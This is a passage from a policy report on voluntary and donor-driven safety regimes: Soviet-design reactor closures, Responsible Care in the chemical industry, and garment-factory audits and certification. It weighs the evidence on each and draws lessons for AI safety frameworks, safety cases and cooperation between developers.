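The G7 programme set no closing dates and did not make its aid depend on closure. The donors added conditions in 1993, when they created the *Nuclear Safety Account* at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The fund paid for urgent improvements in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia, and later at Chernobyl. The table gives the terms as they stood in 2000 and what happened afterwards.

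| Plant | High-risk reactors | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | 1 | Close by 2000, with more than $2 billion in loans and grants expected | Closed December 2000 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | $38 million; one to stop by mid-1998 unless relicensed | Closed at the end of 2004 and 2009 |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 4 | $28 million; phased closure by 1998 if replacement power was available | Two closed around the start of 2003, two in 2006 |
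| Bohunice, Slovakia | 2 | Close in 2006 and 2008 in order to join the EU | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |
| Metsamor, Armenia | 1 | Close in 2004; possible $70 million loan for a gas plant | Still running two decades later |
| Five plants in Russia | 15 | $79 million for upgrades at three plants; no closing dates | None closed before 2016 |

The early agreements left recipients ways to avoid closing their reactors, and the recipients used them. Lithuania's own regulator granted the new licence that let its reactor keep running, and Bulgaria had not found replacement power. Russia had promised only to carry out safety analyses and follow its own licensing rules, and the EBRD found that the Russian regulator did not consider itself bound even by those terms. A bank official admitted that the grants were too small to determine whether a country closed a reactor.

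The prospect of joining the European Union was a far stronger incentive. The EU required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to commit to closing their high-risk reactors, and all eight eventually shut. Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, traces the closures to the accession negotiations. The EU and other donors also helped with the cost. The EBRD set up Bulgaria's *Kozloduy International Decommissioning Support Fund* in June 2001 and similar funds for the other two countries that year. The upgrades seem to have been worthwhile in these countries, because they reduced the risk in the reactors' last years and the reactors still closed in response to a separate, stronger incentive. Donors had no such incentive to offer Russia.

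The argument returned in Ukraine a decade later over more modern reactors. *The Ukrainian nuclear power plant safety upgrade project* (2012), a briefing by the campaign group Bankwatch, objected that an upgrade programme backed by the EBRD and Euratom included many of the measures needed to run the reactors beyond their design lives. Bankwatch later complained that the main environmental assessment had covered only the original lifetimes, although 12 reactors would run for at least ten years longer. Extending these reactors' lives was easier to defend than extending an RBMK's, because their designs could reach an acceptable standard, but defending it still requires an assessment that covers the extra years.

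### What carries over to AI

RAND concludes from the PAL cases that engineers and officials should get to know their counterparts before they urgently need to cooperate. American and Chinese academics already have many contacts. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American work has no foreign co-author. The two governments have talked far less, and official contact can lapse. They opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, according to the nonprofit NTI (2026). NTI held a meeting of experts from both countries at the centre in July.

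RAND is more cautious about sharing technology, because the training on human feedback that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can also make it follow a government's ideology, and a test of hacking ability can become training material for hacking. RAND also worries, in an echo of the fear about Pakistan's weapons, that safety technology ("seatbelts and brakes") might help Chinese organisations move faster on AI. It therefore prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as incident reporting, where China has practical experience that the United States could learn from. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared safety protocols and research on verification, the methods each side could use to check the other's claims. Verification seems particularly suitable because it directly addresses false assurance.

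Ding's more recent research gives a reason not to assume that the rival is always the careless one. He told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power.

The comparison with PALs is weakest on motive. A government wants locks on its weapons because they protect its authority over its officers. A content filter mostly protects outsiders, and a careless developer may see it as a burden. PALs are also designed to be hard to remove, unlike the filters on an open-weight model. However, a company can give away a filter without revealing how its best models work, so the secrecy that prevented sharing with China and Pakistan is less of an obstacle.

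The reactor programme is a better guide to developers' motives, because reactor operators also wanted to keep a valuable product running while outsiders bore much of the risk. An AI company or government that gives safety tools to a careless developer could likewise ask for something in return, such as outside testing or a delay in releasing a dangerous model. The reactor agreements suggest that these terms should be hard to escape, and that the donor should offer something the developer values more than the release, such as access to a large market. The terms for an open-weight model also have to take effect before release, whereas European donors could wait years for a reactor to close and still remove the danger of an accident in its core.

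## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry used Responsible Care to try to improve its own laggards. Western donors could offer a country something in return for closing a reactor, but the chemical companies could only put pressure on each other, and for more than a decade the programme had no outside certification or penalties. It is unusually easy to study because researchers can compare members with non-members using the reports of toxic releases and serious accidents that American chemical plants have to give the government.

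The Responsible Care programme grew out of the worst industrial accident on record. On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008). The whole industry's reputation suffered. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. A company with an excellent record could therefore be harmed by a rival's accident, which gave careful companies a selfish reason to help careless ones.

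### What members promised

In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products after sale.

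The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

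The nuclear industry's equivalent of Responsible Care had the backing of a regulator. American utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute twice showed its private assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Chemical companies promised to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies, which outsiders could easily test. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to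 give the information the programme required.

### Separating joining from improving

The programme's effect is difficult to measure because companies chose whether to join. Suppose members cut their pollution by 2% a year and non-members by 5%. The programme would still have helped if members had the pollution that was hardest to remove and would have cut it by only 1% a year without the programme. The comparison could also overstate the programme's benefit if companies that had already decided to clean up joined to get the credit.

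King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were large companies, well-known ones, and those in dirtier parts of the industry. The heavier polluters may have joined to learn from cleaner companies or to look like them, since they had the most to gain from either.

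Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler analysis. King and Lenox also ran a version with fixed effects, which compares each company or plant with itself over time and so removes any lasting difference between those that joined and those that didn't. In that version, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, the estimate depends entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Membership in the sample grew from 130 companies to 160. The result is therefore weak evidence that the programme did nothing, although neither version gives any sign that it helped.

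The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. Non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew the attention of activists and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution by non-members, and comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

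### Two versions of the pollution result

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address self-selection more directly with instrumental variables. An instrument changes how likely a company is to join but affects the outcome in no other way. The ideal instrument would be a coin toss that decided who joined. The closest they could find, for a company with several plants, was the circumstances of its other plants. If local pressure makes a company clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure shouldn't directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana. They also used past membership, including whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

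Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's results changed between their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, and their 2013 journal article, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* Both cover 1988 to 2001.

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 2,735 | 3,278 |
| Companies | 1,523 | 1,759 |
| Average effect of membership on pollution intensity | 3% to 5% higher, not distinguishable from zero | 15.1% higher |
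| Average effect on total toxicity-weighted pollution | No evidence of a reduction | 15.9% higher |

(Pollution intensity in the working paper is toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, because the government does not publish plants' output.)

The often-cited figure of 7% to 9% higher pollution intensity at member plants comes from the working paper, and only from analyses that estimated the effect separately for different blocks of years. It was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use, and only in some blocks. The working paper's main result is that the true effect probably lay between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The published estimate for intensity falls outside that range, so the size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the sample and method. In both versions, membership did not make the average plant cleaner.

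The instruments have a weakness too. In the working paper, a typical plant had a 91% chance of being in the programme if its owner had been a member the year before, and a 2% chance otherwise, so last year's membership is nearly the same as this year's. If badly run companies were the ones that joined, using last year's membership as an instrument may bring back much of the bias it was meant to remove. The instruments passed statistical checks, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no check can prove an instrument valid.

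Focusing on a typical plant may also be misleading. The working paper reports that average pollution intensity in the 1990s fell by 11.8% a year at member plants and by 2.6% a year at the others. A few extremely dirty plants dominate those averages, while the statistical estimates give every plant's percentage change a similar weight. The working paper finds that membership had a more favourable effect at dirtier plants, perhaps because they had more to learn, and a worse one at cleaner plants, which may have treated joining as a substitute for action. But the reduction from membership was statistically clear at only about 1% of member plants, so the programme can't explain much of the steep fall in the average.

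### Accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction.

In the raw data, members had more accidents than non-members. Slides for a talk on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give yearly rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The estimated benefit of membership therefore depends entirely on the statistical correction for who joined. The corrected estimate implies that member plants were so dangerous that they would have had far more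 accidents if they had not joined.

The instrument this time was hazardous air pollutants' share of a company's toxic releases. Federal rules forced companies to cut those pollutants whether or not they joined Responsible Care. A company with a large share already had to do much of what the programme's pollution code required, so it could gain the publicity of joining at little extra cost. The instrument fails if the same rules also made plants safer in other ways, because the estimate would then attribute the rules' effect to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reply that companies mostly met the rules by burning or absorbing fumes just before release, which has little to do with preventing explosions or falls.

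That reply is reasonable, but the estimates themselves are shaky. The table gives the model's yearly rates for member plants.

| Type of accident | If they had not joined | As members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% | −2.99 points |
| Linked to process safety or breaches of the codes | 6.70% | 0.95% | −5.75 points |
| Fatal | 1.10% | 0.50% | −0.60 points |

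Every accident in the second row also belongs in the first, so the second row's true rate can't be higher. The model estimated each row separately from only a few hundred accidents, and the contradiction gives an idea of how imprecise the estimates are. The first two differences are significant only at the 10% level, and the one for fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with similar non-member plants, a method that adjusts only for differences they could measure. They estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The actual rate was 1.59, a reduction of roughly 30% from the 2.25 expected without the program. This is probably the safer figure to use, and the benefit is still large, worth about $180 million a year by their estimate.

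Later research raises doubts about both the instrument and the programme's lasting value. In an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) found that companies with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members in data from 1996 to 2010. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found the opposite in the earlier years. An instrument can work in either direction, and companies' incentives may have changed, but the reversal makes the explanation based on cheap membership less convincing. In a 2014 paper, Li and colleagues ran a similar accident model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

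### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

If the programme did reduce accidents in the 1990s without reducing pollution, the most likely reason is that a chemical company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes. It loses equipment and output, faces lawsuits and pays more for insurance. After Bhopal, some insurers had refused to cover almost anything involving chemicals. By contrast, many of the pollutants that companies had to report were legal to release, and the people who breathed them could seldom trace an illness to a particular plant years later. Cutting those releases therefore did not necessarily save the company money.

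Preventing accidents is also cheaper than reducing pollution, at least at first. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety depends heavily on the attention of senior managers, and that chief executives will give it more attention if they have to sign a report and discuss it with their peers. Those executives met every quarter, and the leading companies pressed the laggards. Workers then have their own reason to follow safety instructions, because accidents hurt them. Reducing pollution usually requires a company to redesign a process or buy equipment, which takes money as well as executive attention.

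Another, simpler possibility is that plant managers put the process safety code first because companies had created the programme in response to an accident. The studies cannot distinguish this from the explanation about costs. The accident result is also uncertain, so the difference to be explained may be smaller than it seems.

The explanation about costs also suggests that a partly adopted AI safety framework, if it mainly gets executives to focus on safety, should do more to prevent faults that hurt a developer's own customers than to prevent harm to other people. Competition between AI companies should have a similar effect. The exception is when the law or an insurer makes the developer pay for both kinds of harm.

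### Certification after 2005

The programme became stricter partly because of the research. Barnett and King write that its leadership changed after several articles suggested that members had not reduced their pollution, and that the association reportedly later disciplined some members for lax behaviour. In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors, which took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to become certified and had to renew every three years.

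Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) tested whether this reduced accidents by comparing the change in members' accident rate after 2005 with the change at non-members over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the two groups and any trend they share. The published study covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no significant effect.

Certification may still have reduced accidents, because serious accidents are too rare for the study to measure its effect precisely. The 2014 version used a larger sample but still contains only 150 serious accidents in 16 years, 23 of them at member plants after certification became mandatory. Its main estimate is an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants, so certification could have cut their accidents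 by half without the study detecting it. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that safety was already in every company's interest, so the auditors had little to add.

Pollution should be the better test, because the uncertified programme had failed on pollution and plants report theirs every year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made a similar comparison across 821 plants. A 2013 draft had found that certification reduced members' emissions, and Li and colleagues relied on it in 2014 to argue that auditors can fix problems that self-assessment can't. The published article reports no clear effect on average. The auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can have an orderly system without polluting less. Certification has had similar problems at factories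 in other industries.

Li and colleagues repeatedly phoned and emailed the association to ask which companies had been members, but it refused to tell them. So they had to assume that a company listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member in between.

### Whether the better reputation was deserved

Responsible Care succeeded most clearly at what its founders wanted most. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, along with the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of companies not responsible for it moved from their expected values over the next five days.

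Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, close to what the company that had the accident typically lost. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other companies was negligible.

The programme may not be the only reason investors grew calmer after 1989. Memories of Bhopal may have faded, although Barnett and King tested for this and found no sign of it. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also introduced a rule on process safety, which may have settled investors' fears about future regulation. But before the programme, an accident at a member of the association hurt other companies more than an accident at a non-member did, by about 0.8 percentage points, and afterwards that difference disappeared. Neither fading memories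 nor the OSHA rule easily explains this change. It is decent evidence that the programme itself calmed investors, although accidents explain only a tiny part of how share prices move.

This result is not evidence that plants were safer, because Barnett and King measured the reaction to accidents that happened, and an accident that the programme prevented doesn't appear in their data. An accident mostly hurts rivals through the response of the public and the government, and a company can soften that response without changing anything inside the plant. Members gave thousands of plant tours, explained their risks to local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies, while the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King think this outreach reduced the damage "regardless of the performance of the member firms", though they did not measure how much outreach each company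 did.

Some of the reassurance was based on accurate information. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said that he had lost many of his fears after seeing the testing and monitoring, but that it would be "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time. Investors seem not to have treated membership as proof that a company was safer than its peers. When one company had an accident, the shares of other members fell as much as those of non-members.

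The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. By then, King and Lenox had found no pollution benefit from the programme, and according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, nobody had yet tested whether it prevented accidents.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are the only kind that does not depend on a plant's recent performance. Members' overall chance of being inspected was no lower. The study measured inspections, not inspectors' beliefs, so it does not prove that membership misled them. If inspectors did take membership as a sign of safety, the accident records gave them little support.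 In the 2014 data, members had 0.81 serious accidents a year per 100 plants and non-members had 0.64, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

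## Safety certificates for factories

Western clothing brands buy from thousands of factories that their own staff rarely see, so they often ask for a certificate or a report from an outside auditor. More than 250 people died in a fire at a certified factory in Pakistan. Outside certification had no measurable effect on accidents at American chemical companies, but a large American study of other industries found that it reduced injuries by a fifth.

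### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On September 11, 2012, a fire broke out at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building, according to *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, a history by the labour-rights network Clean Clothes Campaign. About one in five died. Official death counts range from 259 to 262 because many bodies were burnt beyond recognition and most workers had no formal contract.

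A federal investigation found that the factory had no fire alarms. Both exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and metal grids covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson doesn't explain why the workers couldn't get out.

Three weeks before the fire, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that covers nine areas, including child labour, minimum wages, and health and safety. Social Accountability International (SAI) wrote the standard, and a related body, SAAS, approved the companies that could certify factories. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate without visiting the factory. It had hired a local firm, RI&CA, which carried out the audits in June and July. SAAS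 had not accredited RI&CA, which approved an unusually high share of Pakistani factories. Ethical Consumer's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* reports that auditors never went to the site, which seems to be true of RINA but not of RI&CA.

Zaheer (2012) explained in a Pakistani newspaper article, *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, that an SA8000 audit examines a company's policies, procedures and documents. Outsiders can't check what the inspectors recorded at Ali Enterprises because RINA says it can't release the audit report for legal reasons. RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed substantially by the time of the fire.

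Workers gave a different explanation. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors or lose their jobs, and one man told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days auditors came. Both accounts could be partly true, since a manager can unlock a door or hang up an extinguisher in a morning. But a company is unlikely to install a fire alarm system for an audit and remove it within two months, so the inspectors probably missed or excused at least some of what investigators found later.

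### Who relied on the audits

The main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain. Campaigners estimated that KiK took 90% of the factory's output, and KiK did not dispute the figure when it saw their report. KiK wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent auditor had inspected the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". KiK also cited the SA8000 certificate and said it had placed its orders in good faith.

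*Pakistan* (2020), an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that the certificate left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the factory safer. The certificate itself probably didn't have this effect, because it was issued only three weeks before the fire. KiK's own audits could have, because they had given the company a clean result on fire safety nine months before the fire.

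SAI and SAAS then called RINA "solely responsible" for the decision to certify the factory, and RINA blamed the government for not following up its inspections. Survivors and labour groups filed a complaint in Italy in 2018, arguing that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and the poor fire systems. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused after months of mediation to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits. An auditor that faces little penalty for passing a dangerous factory has little reason to inspect carefully, especially if a stricter rival would find it harder to attract clients.

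Some rules did change. SAI's board banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan, and RINA says SAAS significantly revised the standard, particularly on fire safety.

### What the Rana Plaza audits left out

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges systemic failures of corporate controlled social auditing* summarises a campaign report that says auditors had declared both Rana Plaza and Ali Enterprises safe.

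"Declared safe" is the campaigners' phrase, and it suggests more than the auditors had checked. In a social audit, the auditors mainly check how a factory treats its workers. They look at wages, working hours and ages, interview some of the staff, and check visible safety equipment such as extinguishers and exit signs. They are not structural engineers and don't calculate whether the columns can carry the floors. After Rana Plaza collapsed, the organisation behind BSCI, one of the main audit schemes, said that its audits did not cover the soundness of buildings. The owner of Rana Plaza had added upper floors without proper permission, and cracks had appeared in the building the day before it fell.

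The audits could therefore have been accurate about everything they covered and still have misled buyers. A brand told that a factory had passed might reasonably assume that someone had checked whether the building would stay up. A more honest auditor would not have prevented this, because the buyers needed a different inspection, one that covered the building's structure.

### The Bangladesh Accord

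In May 2013 clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and the Accord published the results with a deadline for each repair. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in January 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million.

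Most factories fell behind schedule, but by the Accord's own count, they had completed more than 90% of the repairs required by the first inspections when the Accord handed its work to a Bangladeshi body in 2020. This count is much better evidence than a certificate because outsiders could see what each factory was supposed to fix and whether an engineer had confirmed the repair.

It is harder to establish how many lives the repairs saved. Collapses on that scale are so rare that several years without one prove little, and Bangladesh's government and other brands were also inspecting factories. The Accord's inspections also had gaps. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed more than ten people. The Accord's engineers had not inspected the boiler because the programme did not yet cover boilers.

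Physical repairs probably prevent injuries. A systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, particularly when they work without anyone having to decide to use them. A sprinkler is one example. The review found smaller effects, over short follow-up periods, from programmes to improve a workplace's safety climate, the shared sense of how much safety matters there.

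### Certified workplaces with fewer injuries

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for workplace health and safety, since replaced by the similar ISO 45001. It required a company to run a system for managing safety but not to achieve any particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether certified American workplaces were safer anyway.

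They combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury figures that individual workplaces reported to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to LRQA's *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast about an earlier version of the study, ten certification companies supplied just over 1,300 certificates, and the government sends its survey to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year. Private employers must answer it by law.

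As with Responsible Care, workplaces chose whether to take part. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore used propensity score matching. They paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to get certified, based on their earlier characteristics, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. The table uses invented numbers to show how this separates the effect of certification from the effect of which workplaces choose it.

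| | Injuries a year before | Injuries a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 8 | 6 |
| Matched uncertified workplaces | 8 | 7.5 |
| All other uncertified workplaces | 10 | 9.5 |

Certified workplaces ended up with 20% fewer injuries than the workplaces they were matched with, and certification may have caused that difference. A buyer who compares certified workplaces with the others sees a larger gap of 37% (6 injuries against 9.5), but certified workplaces were safer to begin with, and injuries were falling everywhere.

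The real estimate was also 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for those that led to a job transfer or restricted work. Safer workplaces tended to choose certification. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness reduced a workplace's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21%.

A buyer choosing a supplier benefits from both effects, because the certified supplier is safer whatever the reason. But a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory can count only on the 20%. Once every workplace has a certificate, having one no longer helps buyers find the safer workplaces.

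If a new manager who takes safety seriously also seeks a certificate, matching can attribute the effects of the manager's work to the certificate. Employers also report their own injuries, and pressure to look compliant can discourage reporting. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a published talk to Australian inspectors, describes field workers at one company who told the safety researcher David Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide. Certification could also improve record-keeping, in which case the true benefit would be larger than 20%.

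### Why other countries give different answers

A Danish study published the same year found no benefit after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The workplaces that got certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and a 15% lower risk three years after it.

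This may mean that certification attracted workplaces that were already safer and did not improve them. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that workplaces may instead have improved while preparing for the certificate, in which case the 14% would include some of its benefit. The margins of error are also wide enough that a further improvement of about 10% could have gone undetected, although one of 20% would be hard to reconcile with the figures.

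Two smaller studies in Spain, discussed in the LRQA podcast, found that companies had worse accident rates than others when they decided to seek certification. A Spanish buyer who took a certificate as a sign of a good safety record could therefore have chosen the more dangerous supplier. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), another American study, supports the more favourable result. It found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed manufacturers, most of all where operations were complex and a fault could spread quickly.

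Certification probably prevents some injuries in some countries, but it is much less clear that it prevents disasters. Most workplace injuries are far less serious than a factory fire, and the earlier version of the American study gave only an imprecise estimate for the most severe cases. A good record on everyday injuries can even give false assurance. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people, the crew had held a ceremony to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

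### Decoupling in certified workplaces

Research on safety culture, the habits and beliefs that shape how an organisation deals with danger, offers several explanations for why a certificate only sometimes goes with real safety. If decoupling is the main problem, we would expect certified workplaces to have plenty of policies and meetings but do little to prevent particular accidents.

*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces and found it in only a small group of the certified ones. Decoupling therefore seems to be real but unusual, at least in Denmark. But the workplaces reported on themselves, so the survey may have missed those best at hiding it. The Danish results are also a poor guide to Karachi, where Ali Enterprises had registered only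 268 workers with the social security institution.

### Checks that could not have found the danger

An honest, hard-working inspector can still have no real chance of finding a fault. Rae and Alexander (2017) call this probative blindness in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. It occurs when a safety activity gives people much more confidence than its ability to reveal problems justifies.

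One of their examples is the Boeing 787. In January 2013 batteries failed on two of the aircraft, and one battery caught fire. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had scanned each battery for defects such as stray debris and wrinkles. Investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show these defects, so a clean scan could give people false reassurance.

The 787 also shows how several organisations can rely on a single weak test. GS Yuasa had driven a nail through one battery cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The engineering company Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk calculations, Boeing used Thales's, and the American aviation regulator reviewed the result. The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two such failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours, although at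 that rate the chance of even one was less than 1 in 190,000. In the SA8000 case, three organisations similarly relied on a subcontractor's visit.

Rae and Alexander list seven conditions that encourage probative blindness. These include a strong belief that the system is already safe, a focus on complying with rules, and the view that a successful inspection finds nothing. Probative blindness is also more likely when inspectors lack the necessary skills or when nobody has the time or money to fix what they find. The theory predicts that under these conditions an inspection will pass a dangerous system and leave people more confident in it.

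They also describe people repeating a test until they get the result they want. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew explained away signs that the well was leaking, tried a different version of the test, and took the result as a pass. KiK says it audited the factory until there were no fire safety findings left, which may be another example. The repeated audits were useful if the owners made repairs between them. But the owners may have only learned what the auditor looked for, in which case each audit made the next one less informative. KiK's statement doesn't establish which happened.

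The theory fits these disasters well, but the evidence for it is limited. Rae and Alexander studied four accidents, which they chose because mistaken beliefs had played a large part in them. They present the seven conditions as tentative hypotheses. They also think many organisations have these conditions, perhaps most of those that work with dangerous systems. Few of those organisations have a disaster, so the conditions can't predict one very precisely.

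Another difficulty is that an inspection may find nothing either because the factory is safe or because the inspectors missed its faults. To tell which, someone has to know whether the inspection would have found a fault if there had been one. A brand could test this by having a supplier leave a few known, harmless violations in place and counting how many the auditors report.

### Safety work and the safety of work

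*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) argues more broadly that safety work is largely a performance. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training records. The safety of work is whether people avoid getting hurt, which depends on their surroundings, their tools, how they do the job and who is there to help. Safety work may prevent injuries, but it also reassures customers and regulators, who would otherwise not let the company operate.

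In a talk to inspectors, Provan mentions a 26-page set of instructions for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Such a document can protect a company from criticism without changing how anyone sprays weeds. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administrative work and on demonstrating safety, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve.

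If this is right, more safety work should reduce injuries only when it changes something about the job itself. The review of safety interventions supports this, since physical changes worked best, and so does the Danish finding that severe accidents did not fall further after certification. The American studies are evidence against the stronger claim that management systems are mostly for show. Rae told the inspectors that there was very little specific evidence connecting safety work to the safety of work, but he accepted that the two are connected and that safety work sometimes makes a big difference. The American study published four years later supplies some of that evidence, although it doesn't show what certified workplaces did differently.

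The distinction also helps explain how the Accord differed from the audits before it. An audit report is safety work, and a brand could file one without anything in the factory changing. The Accord also required safety work, in the form of inspections and published reports, but it tied this work to physical repairs that brands were contractually required to make sure were completed.

### Paper safety in AI

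Some AI companies have begun to use safety cases, which they borrowed from older industries. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system should be safe enough for a particular use, and gives the evidence for each step. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that safety cases for AI could become "paper safety", in which the document only serves to approve a decision the company has already made.

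The standard example is the RAF Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after a safety case for the fleet was completed. Rae and Alexander cite the official review, which found that the people preparing the case already believed the aircraft was safe and concentrated more on showing this than on looking for dangers in an old and heavily modified design.

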